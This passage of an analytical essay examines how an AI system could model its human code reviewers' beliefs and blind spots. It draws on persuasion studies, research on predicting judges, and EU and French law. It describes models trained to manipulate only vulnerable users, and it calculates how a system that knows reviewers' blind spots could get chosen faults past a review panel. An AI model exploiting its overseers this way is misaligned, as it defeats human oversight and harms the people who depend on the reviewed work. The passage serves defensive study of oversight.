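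Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model on five consecutive days. The model had either a profile from a survey, summaries of the earlier conversations, or no personal information. How close people felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalization, although personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Remembering a user therefore does not seem to create a much closer relationship by itself. Reviewers who work with the same AI system every day may come to see it differently even if it stores nothing about them.

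### Learning which users to manipulate

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to change people's minds. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn whom to target through the rewards it receives in training. They trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

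The models trained by Wen and colleagues exploited weaknesses that many evaluators share, whereas these models treated some users differently from others. They did not necessarily infer what anyone believed, because to earn the reward, a model needs only some sign that a user will respond well to manipulation.

Selective misbehavior is hard to detect. If a model manipulates only the vulnerable 2% of users, an auditor who reads conversations with 20 randomly chosen users has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of including at least one of them. Similarly, if the payroll company tests its AI system with an invented reviewer, the explanations could be honest for that reviewer but misleading for Ruth.

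Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can teach a model, not how often real people would be fooled. It also concerns training on users' own feedback. A company that never trained its system on reviewers' reactions would not create this particular incentive.

### Reviewers and voters

These persuasion experiments mostly tested members of the public, and none tested professional reviewers checking evidence. Most of the experiments were about political or social opinions, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Ruth can test the code by running it, and she knows more about payroll than most people know about a policy they have just been asked to discuss.

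Knowing more about an issue may offer some protection against AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, in conversations with the public. The AI systems moved people 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Their advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and a smaller but still substantial 5.4 points among those who knew more.

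The AI systems' advantage seems to come largely from how much they can write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A code reviewer who has to read a long, confident explanation of every change may be swayed in the same way, even if the system knows nothing about her.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use in everyday life. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their known opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly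 challenged other participants' opinions moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

These chatbots had information on which side each person was on, but the covert one rarely had an occasion to use it. Universal basic income never came up for 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot. If its whole effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from the other 60%, the average effect among them was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because the covert chatbot mentioned the subject only a few times and in passing.

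An AI system under review has a regular chance to persuade its reviewer, because Ruth has to read about each change to judge it and the system can write the explanation. In this respect her position is closer to the open conversation, where the shift in attitudes corresponded to 21 percentage points of support on a yes-or-no question. We can't predict her verdicts from that figure, but it shows how a moderate average shift can reverse many individual decisions when people have to choose a side.

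Wen and colleagues' experiments come closer to code review, but their models had no information about the evaluators they misled. To test directly whether such information adds to the danger, researchers could give an AI system a reviewer's own records, another reviewer's records or none, and compare how many faulty changes the reviewer approves. Including another reviewer's records would show whether the content of the records matters or only the instruction to tailor arguments to the reviewer.

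Most persuasion experiments also give the AI a harder task than it would face with Ruth. They measure whether it can change people's minds, but Ruth already believes the tax library rounds correctly. To get a rounding fault past her, the AI only has to avoid giving her a reason to doubt that.

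## What predictability does to judges and review panels

If an AI system can predict what Ruth will approve, it can get a rounding fault approved without changing her mind. The best evidence on predicting particular overseers comes from courts, which publish many of their decisions and often name the judge. Researchers have predicted judges' decisions fairly well. Being predictable doesn't necessarily make a judge bad, but predictable mistakes are dangerous. Someone who knows what each reviewer misses can often get a fault past a whole panel, even if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

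### Eight votes and a missing ninth

*Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011) tests whether a program with no information about the law can predict a justice's vote from the other eight votes in the case and all nine justices' votes in earlier cases. The program sorts the justices and the cases into blocks, and assumes that a vote depends only on the justice's block and the case's block. One block might contain three justices who usually vote together in civil rights cases. Since nobody knows the right way to sort the justices and cases, the program averages over many possibilities and gives more weight to those that better fit the voting record.

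The researchers compared the real court with an "ideal court", whose justices judge each case independently and without fixed leanings. They simulated this court by shuffling the votes in each real case among the nine justices. A 6–3 decision stayed 6–3, with three dissenters chosen at random. The best practical strategy for predicting a justice's vote in such a court is to guess that the justice sided with the majority of the other eight. The table compares this majority rule with the program on real votes from 1953 to 2004.

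| Cases | Majority rule | Program |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 83% |
| At least two dissenters | 53% | 73% |
| 5–4 decisions | 28% | 77% |

In the ideal court, the program got 71% of all votes right, the same as the majority rule. The extra 12 points in the real court therefore come from stable patterns in who votes with whom.

In these 5–4 cases, the rule is right only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the missing justice was one of the five in the majority, the other eight split 4–4 and the rule has to guess. If the justice was one of the four dissenters, the others split 5–3 and the rule picks the wrong side. Its accuracy is therefore 5/9 × 1/2, or about 28%. The program's advantage in these cases is 49 points over the rule and 27 points over a coin toss.

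The program uses the other eight votes from the same case to predict a justice's vote, so it isn't forecasting. In an earlier study of the court's 2002 term, legal experts who had to predict votes in advance were right 67.9% of the time. The program is more like someone who has seen Ruth's verdict and wants to guess Petra's, whereas an AI system deciding what to submit to Ruth has to predict her verdict in advance, as the experts did.

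Patterns in justices' votes have several possible causes. Justices who vote together may share an outlook, or they may influence each other. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *Advanced statistical analysis highlights the role of interaction between judges*, Eddie Lee and George Cantwell analyzed votes from 1946 to 2021 and found that interactions between justices significantly shape their decisions. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note that voting records cannot show whether a pattern comes from the justices' attitudes or from the mix of cases. A court that hears fewer politically charged cases may look less predictable even if its members have not changed.

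### A separate model for each judge

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested whether a model trained on one judge's rulings predicts that judge better than a general model does. The study used 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider but does not specify how to weigh them. A language model extracted facts from each ruling, such as each parent's request, the child's wishes and any history of violence. Simpler programs then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both in turn.

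Zambrano built separate models for 13 judges, each with 308 to 824 rulings, and a general model from 11,975 rulings by other judges. Code words replaced the judges' names because French law forbids profiling named judges. The best judge-specific model had an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model.

The F1 score for each outcome combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

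The best model was tested on 63 rulings outside its training data. It classified all seven shared arrangements and all 15 rulings for the father correctly, but mislabeled three of the 41 rulings for the mother as shared arrangements. Recall for shared arrangements was therefore 100% and precision was 70%, which gives an F1 of 82.4%. The F1 was 96.2% for rulings for the mother and 100% for rulings for the father, so the average across the three categories was 92.85%.

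That score reflects only three mistakes, and it is the highest of 78 scores across 13 judges, three kinds of program and two training runs. In the other run with the same kind of program, this judge's model scored 86.54%, below the general model's 88.59% on the same rulings. The 82.63% is also not directly comparable, because it comes from a test on other judges' rulings.

A fairer comparison tests both models on the same judge's rulings. With one kind of program, the judge-specific model did better for all 13 judges, by about 5 points on average. With each of the other two kinds, it did better for nine. Since the judge-specific models learned from far fewer rulings, this is reasonable evidence that judges differ in ways that a model can learn.

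Some of the advantage may have other causes. Many cases involved siblings, and the judge-specific model would have had an unfair advantage if one child's ruling was in the training data and another's was in the test data. Most of the 13 judges sat in one city, so their models may have learned local conditions as well as personal habits. The extracted facts also came from the rulings, and judges may describe the facts in a way that supports the decision they have already made.

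### Flowcharts for bail decisions

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, looked for rules simple enough for a person to read. It covered 22,361 bail decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or set an amount to pay before release. Magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases.

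For each of 21 magistrates, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about matters such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. Each path through a tree had at most five questions. For 17 of the magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of their decisions.

But before fitting these trees, the researchers removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good simple tree could explain. If a tree matches 85% of the remaining 82% and gets the removed cases wrong, it matches only about 70% of all decisions. When the researchers fitted slightly simpler trees to all the cases, the best tree reached 85% for only four magistrates. They also meant the trees to describe past decisions, not to forecast new ones.

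The removed cases help explain when simple rules fail. The researchers read the records of 100 of these cases and found that each involved an error on a form, a defendant's history in another county, or details missing from the data, such as how severe an assault was. The magistrates had often responded to something the trees could not take into account. A model of Ruth based on her logs would have a similar weakness if she heard about a problem from a colleague in the hallway.

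The magistrates also followed different rules. When the researchers matched similar cases, the outcomes agreed about 76% of the time if the same magistrate had decided both, and about 55% if different magistrates had. The decision trees for two of the magistrates produced different results in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger.

### Condorcet's argument for panels

One remedy for individual quirks is to have several people decide together. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns groups that choose between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. It makes two assumptions about the voters:

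- **Competence:** each voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50%.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of nine 98.0%. One reviewer's mistake doesn't change the panel's decision as long as most of the others avoid it.

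Independence among reviewers is hard to achieve. Even those who never speak to each other may make the same mistakes because they read the same misleading explanation or worked in the same noisy office.

At the payroll company, the problem is worse. If Petra always repeats Ruth's verdict, the two form a majority on every change, so Imran's vote never changes the outcome and the panel is exactly as good as Ruth alone.

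Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes cost a panel of AI judges. Nine language models from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately:

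effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For these models φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number of independent votes above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member (71.8%). In a simulation, a panel of nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

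People did better in the same study, where Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set. The comparison favors people somewhat, because other people's answers defined what counted as correct. People also disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable minority views. The models are no longer the newest, and the correlation may differ in code review. Still, a company that replaced its three reviewers with three different AI models could not assume it was getting three independent opinions.

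### When someone chooses the fault

A panel can also fail when its members' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose again that faults in payroll code come in ten equally common kinds. Each reviewer always misses two kinds, picked at random and separately for each reviewer, and always catches the other eight. Knowing which kinds Ruth misses therefore doesn't help predict which ones Imran or Petra misses.

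A fault that arrives at random has a 20% chance of getting past any one reviewer. The company accepts a change if at least two reviewers approve it, so the chance that the fault gets through is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

Now suppose that the AI system knows everyone's blind spots and can choose which kind of fault to submit. It succeeds if at least two reviewers miss the same kind. Each reviewer's two blind spots can be any of 45 pairs. Whatever Ruth's pair is, 28 of Imran's 45 possible pairs don't overlap with it. If his is one of those, 15 of Petra's 45 possible pairs don't overlap with either. The chance of no overlap is therefore 28/45 × 15/45, or about 21%, so the system succeeds about 79% of the time.

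The company could instead require all three reviewers to approve. A random fault would then get through 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. A system that knows all the blind spots would need a kind of fault that all three reviewers miss, and the chance that one exists is about 8%.

The system may be able to predict only some of the reviewers well. If it can predict only Ruth's blind spots, it can submit a fault that she will miss. It then succeeds if Imran or Petra also misses the fault, which happens 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). The table gives the chance of success in each case.

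| Whose blind spots the system knows | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Ruth's | 36% | 4% |
| Ruth's and Imran's | 50% | 7.6% |
| Everyone's | 79% | 8.0% |

The reviewers' blind spots are equally unrelated in every row, so checking whether their past errors are correlated would not show whether the company is safe from a system that has studied the reviewers.

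Condorcet's theorem does not apply when a party can choose which tasks the panel reviews. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time overall may be right far less often on one kind of task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which witnesses seem honest but are lying. When each reviewer is right less than half the time, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%. The party choosing the tasks can keep sending the panel tasks of this kind.

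Two obvious defenses are to require unanimous approval and to enlarge the panel. Requiring unanimity cuts the informed system's chance of getting a fault through from 79% to 8%, but it also blocks more good work. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes, independently of the others, a majority rule blocks 0.7% of them and a unanimous rule blocks 14%. With nine reviewers and a majority rule, a random fault gets through about 2% of the time and one chosen by the informed system about 19%. But enlarging the panel helps only if the new reviewers miss different kinds of fault. If all nine miss the same two kinds, the figures are 20% and 100%, the same as for a single reviewer.

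The calculation assumes that the system knows the reviewers' blind spots perfectly and that reviewers never catch anything in those blind spots by chance. Real systems have to infer blind spots from past behavior, and so far they have been poor at inferring specific opinions. The 79% is therefore an upper limit for a panel like this one, not an estimate of what current systems can do.

### Shouldn't a good judge be predictable?

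Many lawyers would defend predictability on the grounds that if like cases deserve like treatment, people should be able to work out in advance how a judge will rule. Manchanda and colleagues connect predictability to an old debate about rules and standards. Rules, such as automatic release for certain minor charges, make decisions consistent and predictable. Standards, such as whether there is clear and convincing evidence that a person is dangerous, leave room for individual circumstances but make the result harder to predict.

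An unpredictable judge may simply be inconsistent, and the ideal court does not address this possibility because Guimerà and Sales-Pardo assume that every case raises new issues that earlier decisions cannot easily settle. They acknowledge that if all cases were identical, even perfectly independent justices could vote the same way every time and be easy to predict.

The objection holds for verdicts but not for errors. For example, three reviewers might each work alone and face the same ten kinds of fault.

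| Reviewer | A random fault gets through | A chosen fault gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every fault | 0% | 0% |
| Always misses the same two kinds | 20% | 100% |
| Misses one fault in five, at random | 20% | 20% |

The reviewer in the top row is perfectly predictable, but a system that studies her learns only that it has to fix its faults, which is what the company wants. The other two reviewers make the same number of mistakes as each other, but studying them lets a system exploit only the one whose mistakes are predictable. Predictability is therefore dangerous only when someone can tell in advance which verdicts will be wrong.

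Random mistakes also offer little protection if the system can keep trying. If it submits ten faulty changes to the reviewer in the bottom row, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one through.

Accuracy scores don't reflect this distinction. A program could score 100% at predicting the verdicts of both reviewers in the top two rows, even though one is an excellent safeguard and the other is easy to get around.

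### Predictable errors in court

All three court studies measure how well a model matches judges' decisions, and none measures whether those decisions were correct. A decision to grant bail might count as a mistake if the defendant later failed to appear or committed another crime, but Manchanda and colleagues did not have the data to judge this. They suggest that good data on reoffending would make it possible.

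The results show signs of both good and bad predictability. Some of the most useful predictors were special categories that the county's bail rules single out for a hearing, such as being charged with a new offense while on pretrial release. A magistrate who gives weight to these may be applying the rules as intended. But whether the defendant was African American was also among the 15 most important predictors for 12 of the 21 magistrates. That doesn't prove that race influenced their decisions, because race may be correlated with something missing from the data. If race did influence them, those decisions would be predictable but wrong, and predicting them correctly would still raise the accuracy score.

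Disagreement between judges is indirect evidence of error. If every Supreme Court case has one right answer, at least four of the nine votes in a 5–4 decision are wrong, or 44%. The program failed to predict 23% of the votes in these cases. Even if all the votes it missed were wrong, at least 21% of the votes were both wrong and correctly predicted. So some errors are predictable, at least by a program that has seen the other eight votes.

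The argument assumes that there is a right answer. One could fairly object that two judges can weigh a child's interests differently without either misapplying the law, especially since French law does not rank the factors. But Condorcet's theorem also requires a correct answer, so anyone who makes this objection can't use the theorem to justify having several judges. Even if the assumption holds, the calculation doesn't reveal which votes were wrong, so it can't help a court correct its errors or a litigant exploit them.

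Litigants also have fewer ways to use such knowledge than an AI system. Defendants cannot change their age or choose a lenient magistrate if the court assigns cases at random. Parents can change what they ask for, and the requests of parents and children were the most informative group of facts in Zambrano's models. But parents cannot draft twenty versions of their family's history and submit the one that suits the judge. An AI system that writes code can do nearly the same with every change, by drafting many versions and submitting the one that suits its reviewer.

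Mistakes are easier to find in code review than in the courts, because customers' error reports eventually reveal many of them. The payroll company could therefore list the faults each reviewer approved and see whether they are of the same few kinds. If the faults Ruth approved are spread over all ten kinds, a system that predicts her verdicts has little to exploit. If nearly all of them involve rounding, the system can exploit that weakness even if her other verdicts are hard to predict.

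## The law on inferred beliefs

A list of the faults Ruth approved would help the payroll company repair its reviews, but it would also be information about Ruth. Whether the law restricts inferring her beliefs from the list depends largely on what those beliefs are about. European law strongly restricts inferences about a person's politics or religion, but places much weaker limits on inferring that a reviewer trusts a tax library. France has gone further to protect one kind of overseer, judges, by making it a crime to use their identities to predict their decisions.

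### When an inference is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were personal data about both the candidate and the examiner. Ruth's comments on a code change are likewise information about her as well as the code. An inference from those comments that she trusts the tax library is almost certainly personal data if the company knows it is about her.

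A company may use personal data if it has a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. The GDPR does not prohibit profiling, as Shefet explains in *Profiling of judges* (2020), and its definition of profiling includes predicting someone's reliability, behavior or performance at work. But a company that collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. If the payroll company operated in the EU, it would have to justify letting its AI system predict Ruth's verdicts from records the company had supplied for fixing code.

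The GDPR is much stricter about "special categories" of data, which include data revealing political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Ruth's view of a tax library is hardly a philosophical belief, so it gets only the ordinary protection. Imran's case is less clear because the GDPR lists union membership, not support for a union. His lawyer could argue that supporting a union drive is a political opinion, but his employer could dispute this.

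### Wrong guesses and probable ones

In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with facts that data reveal only indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of these declarations online. They could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader might infer the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing special-category data, although the declaration did not mention sexual orientation.

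Critics object that this reasoning could apply to almost anything. GPT-4o could distinguish Republicans from Democrats moderately well based on their comments on non-political subjects, so a comment about music might count as data on political opinions. The Court rejected two ways of narrowing the rule in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect, and even if the company was not trying to learn anything sensitive.

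An inference does not have to be certain, either. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the buyer will take the medicine. It did not say how probable an inference must be, which is now the main point of dispute. A low threshold protects people like Imran, who could lose a promotion because of a bad guess. But a threshold low enough to include every weak correlation would put most ordinary text in the special categories.

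Someone who has been wrongly profiled may also struggle to get a remedy. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's political affinities from social and demographic criteria, and a man sued because the affinity it assigned him offended him. In 2023, the Court held that he did not have to show serious harm to get compensation, but that a breach of the GDPR was not enough by itself. Correcting a false inference can also require people to reveal their actual beliefs. For example, if Imran does not support the union, he may have to tell his manager what he does think.

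The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would leave most of this unchanged. A leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, but the Commission dropped this limit from the published proposal. The proposal would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite its developer's efforts to keep them out. If removing the data took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to stop the system from using them to produce outputs.

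### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the GDPR gives people too little control over conclusions others draw about them. For example, the right to transfer data to another service covers only data the person provided. The right to correct data is also hard to use against a prediction that nobody can check.

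They proposed a new right covering inferences that are hard to verify, used in important decisions, and either invasive or damaging to someone's reputation. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards. The payroll company would have trouble explaining why the files Imran opens are an acceptable basis for guessing his views on unions.

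One objection is that the GDPR already requires fair processing and accurate data, so courts could reach the same result without a new right. Wachter and Mittelstadt doubted this because the Court had held in 2014 that people applying for residence permits had no right to see the legal analysis in their files, only the personal data it used. Companies may also object that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets.

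A reliability requirement could even encourage surveillance, since a company with weak evidence about Imran could strengthen it by watching him more closely. A reliable inference about Ruth's blind spots also damages the review more than an unreliable one. The proposal would therefore protect the review only if someone judged the purpose of the inference unacceptable.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which inferences people find acceptable. The researchers used a program to draw inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out to them, and the program added the remaining ones it scored as most sensitive, for a total of 215.

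The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort depended most on whether an inference was both intrusive and surprising. The 23 inferences rated high on both had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 4.82 for the 82 rated lowest on both. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they rated inaccurate and 15 they rated accurate. False inferences therefore bothered people at least as often as true ones, which supports the Court's decision not to make protection depend on accuracy.

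Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and for what. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform using it to improve its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers using it to target ads, and 2.34 for outside tools using it to act on the user's behalf. Because each recipient had a different purpose, the ratings don't show whether the recipient or the purpose mattered more.

The study had few participants, most of them young and familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' program and may differ from those ChatGPT makes. The ratings did not cover employers. But participants were more protective of personal matters than professional ones, and rules based on such preferences would protect Imran's union sympathies better than Ruth's trust in the tax library.

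### Freedom of thought

Human rights law offers a potentially stronger protection because it treats freedom of thought as absolute. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may sometimes limit how people express their religion or beliefs, but they may not limit thought itself, even in an emergency. In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that this freedom has four parts:

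- People do not have to reveal their thoughts.
- Nobody may punish them for their thoughts.
- Nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means.
- States must create conditions in which people can think freely.

This approach is attractive because a company's business interests could not outweigh the right. But people constantly infer each other's thoughts, so an absolute ban would rule out ordinary conversation and software that works out what a student has misunderstood. Defenders can limit the right to protection against coercive or covert methods, but deciding which methods count requires much of the balancing that an absolute right was supposed to avoid.

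Another objection is that inferring a thought is different from gaining access to it. Imran's unopened files are consistent with several beliefs, so a guess based on them may not reveal any thought he has had. This objection is weaker when someone acts on the guess, because a manager who punishes Imran for an opinion he does not hold still makes that opinion risky to hold.

The Covenant binds states, so it would affect the payroll company mainly through national laws. Even a generous reading of it might not help Ruth, because an AI system that submits only changes she is likely to approve doesn't punish her or alter her thoughts, and it needn't reveal them to any person.

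### Emotions, eyes and nerves

Laws on biometric and neural data seem more relevant to the eye-tracking experiments, but they cover little of what those experiments tried to infer. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies to inferring emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or typing rhythm, but not from the content of someone's writing.

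An employer therefore could not use AI to detect anger in Ruth's face, but this ban would not stop it from looking for anger in her comments. If an employer gave its staff the chatbot that adapted its arguments to people's heart rate and pupil size, the ban would probably apply, because the chatbot had instructions to infer their emotional state. The ban would probably allow an employer to infer from Ruth's gaze whether she understood a line of code or trusts a library, because neither is an emotion.

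The Act also bans using biometric data to sort individuals by political opinions, union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. This limits belief inference directly, but only for a few kinds of belief and one kind of evidence. The ban might stop the company from inferring Imran's union membership from his eye movements, but probably not from a log of the files he opened.

A system that infers intentions from biometric data could fall under the Act's rules for high-risk AI. The program that guessed which question a reader had in mind might be an example. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules to December 2027.

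In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws cover information from measuring the activity of the nervous system, though Connecticut's is limited to the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). None of the definitions fits ordinary eye tracking well, because the camera records where a person's eyes point, not what their nerves are doing. California's definition also excludes information inferred from non-neural data, and Montana's law treats pupil dilation as non-neural. None of the definitions covers inferences from comments or choices.

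California's general privacy law is more useful here. It counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's attitudes, behavior or abilities, and it applies to employees. In California, Ruth could have a right to see such a profile, even though it isn't based on data from her nervous system.

### France's ban on profiling judges

The French rule grew out of a 2016 law that provided for free online access to court decisions. According to Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), the lawyer and machine learning expert Michaël Benesty published an analysis in 2016 showing that some judges rejected almost all asylum requests while others rejected very few. A website called SupraLegem let the public make similar comparisons.

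One of the site's two creators, writing as pommedeterresautee in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, says the two built it to search tax decisions and that judges' names did not improve the model. But judges' unions told an official inquiry that the site had labeled judges as for or against foreigners. The unions warned that litigants could use such labels to seek a friendlier judge or try to have an unfriendly one removed from a case. The inquiry recommended regulating predictive tools through transparency, light public oversight and certification, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

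Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018), in *Amendement No 1425*, proposed a ban on reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analyzing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. They wanted to prevent rankings that would present one judge as harsher than another, or as more likely to side with women than with men. Parliament adopted the ban, which became law in March 2019. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

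The law covers effects as well as purposes, so someone could break it without intending to profile a judge. The word "supposed" means that a mistaken profile counts too.

The ban's stated aim was to protect the courts as well as the judges' privacy. According to Shefet, the Constitutional Council accepted that profiling could expose judges to pressure or lead litigants to choose courts in ways that distort justice. Supporters of another amendment in the Assemblée nationale argued that judges cannot cite privacy to remove their names from decisions, because they act as a public authority. These supporters still considered the rating of judges a real danger.

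Critics argue that the ban blocks public scrutiny. During the debate, the opposition member Sébastien Huyghe said the ban hid differences between judges when parliament should be trying to reduce them. In the Verfassungsblog article, Langford and Madsen argue that the ban violates freedom of expression because it covers academic research, and perhaps even traditional legal scholarship that attributes a doctrine to a particular judge. Analysis can also help judges. JURIST's *New France law bans use of analytics to determine judge behavior* quotes a Texas judge who said she would love to see statistics on her own decisions.

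The critics are most persuasive about research. The study of Texas magistrates found that a defendant's race helped predict many of their bail decisions, and French researchers who published such findings about named judges would risk prosecution.

The argument about choosing a court is also weaker than it looks. Shefet points out that jurisdiction rules leave litigants little choice, and that assigning judges by lottery would reduce the problem without restricting analysis. But a lottery would not stop lawyers from adapting their arguments once they know who the judge is.

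### What happened after the ban

A working group reviewed the system in the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025). The group heard from more than 60 people and found no prosecutions under the ban. Legal publishers and technology companies had avoided profiling judges, but unofficial profiling continued in private, starting with simple web searches. The group considered the ban largely ineffective, partly because French authorities cannot easily enforce it against people abroad.

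The ban may therefore have done more to stop public analysis than secret analysis, because researchers have to publish their results and a litigant who profiles a judge privately has little reason to reveal it. Companies could also move to analysis the ban does not clearly cover. ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* reports that Prédictice, a French legal analytics company, would probably analyze courts instead of individual judges.

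The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), France's largest judges' union, wants courts to remove judges' names from all published decisions. It argues that statistics on individual judges pressure them to change how they decide cases. The statistics can also mislead, because a presiding judge may sit with different colleagues at almost every hearing.

The working group agreed almost unanimously that courts should remove the names of judges, clerks and lawyers before publishing decisions online. It would also keep the ban. Its recommendation was mainly a precaution, as the group found only one confirmed case in which open data had led directly to threats or a confrontation. In that case, a judge was on vacation when other vacationers demanded an explanation of past decisions. Opponents, including another judges' union and several lawyers' groups, replied that names make judges accountable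 and that lawyers need to know who a judge is before they can ask that judge to step aside for bias.

### The person and the office

The French ban is unusual because it restricts predictions about people who hold a particular office. Most of the other rules protect people from exposure, unfair treatment or manipulation, whatever their job. They protect the independence of a review only when undermining it also violates the reviewer's own rights.

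Some attacks do not involve personal data. If developers train an AI system on pooled verdicts from which nobody can identify an individual, the system can learn which faults reviewers tend to miss without holding personal data about Ruth, Imran or Petra. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, including by staying aware of their own tendency to rely too much on AI. But it sets no specific limit on what a system may learn about its overseers, and a payroll company's coding assistant might not count as high-risk.

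Ruth's consent would leave the same gap. If she freely agreed to let the AI system study her reviews, most of the privacy objections would disappear. But the system could still use what it learned to get rounding faults past her, and the customers' employees, who never agreed to this, would then be paid the wrong amount.

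## Protecting overseers from being modeled

The law leaves the payroll company largely free to decide what its AI system may learn about its reviewers, so protecting the review would be up to the company. It could reduce what reviewers' words and eye movements reveal, keep their records away from the system, make reviews harder to predict, and test whether the system adapts its work to individual reviewers. Researchers have mostly studied the first approach, which protects people's privacy much better than it protects a review.

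### Rewriting revealing text

People are not good at hiding clues in their own writing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short comments from SynthPAI, a collection written by invented users. A language model could infer one personal attribute from each comment. Participants recognized that attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

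The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. They gave ChatGPT the same task and ran the comments through Rescriber, a tool that replaces personal details with placeholders or vaguer terms.

| Who or what rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
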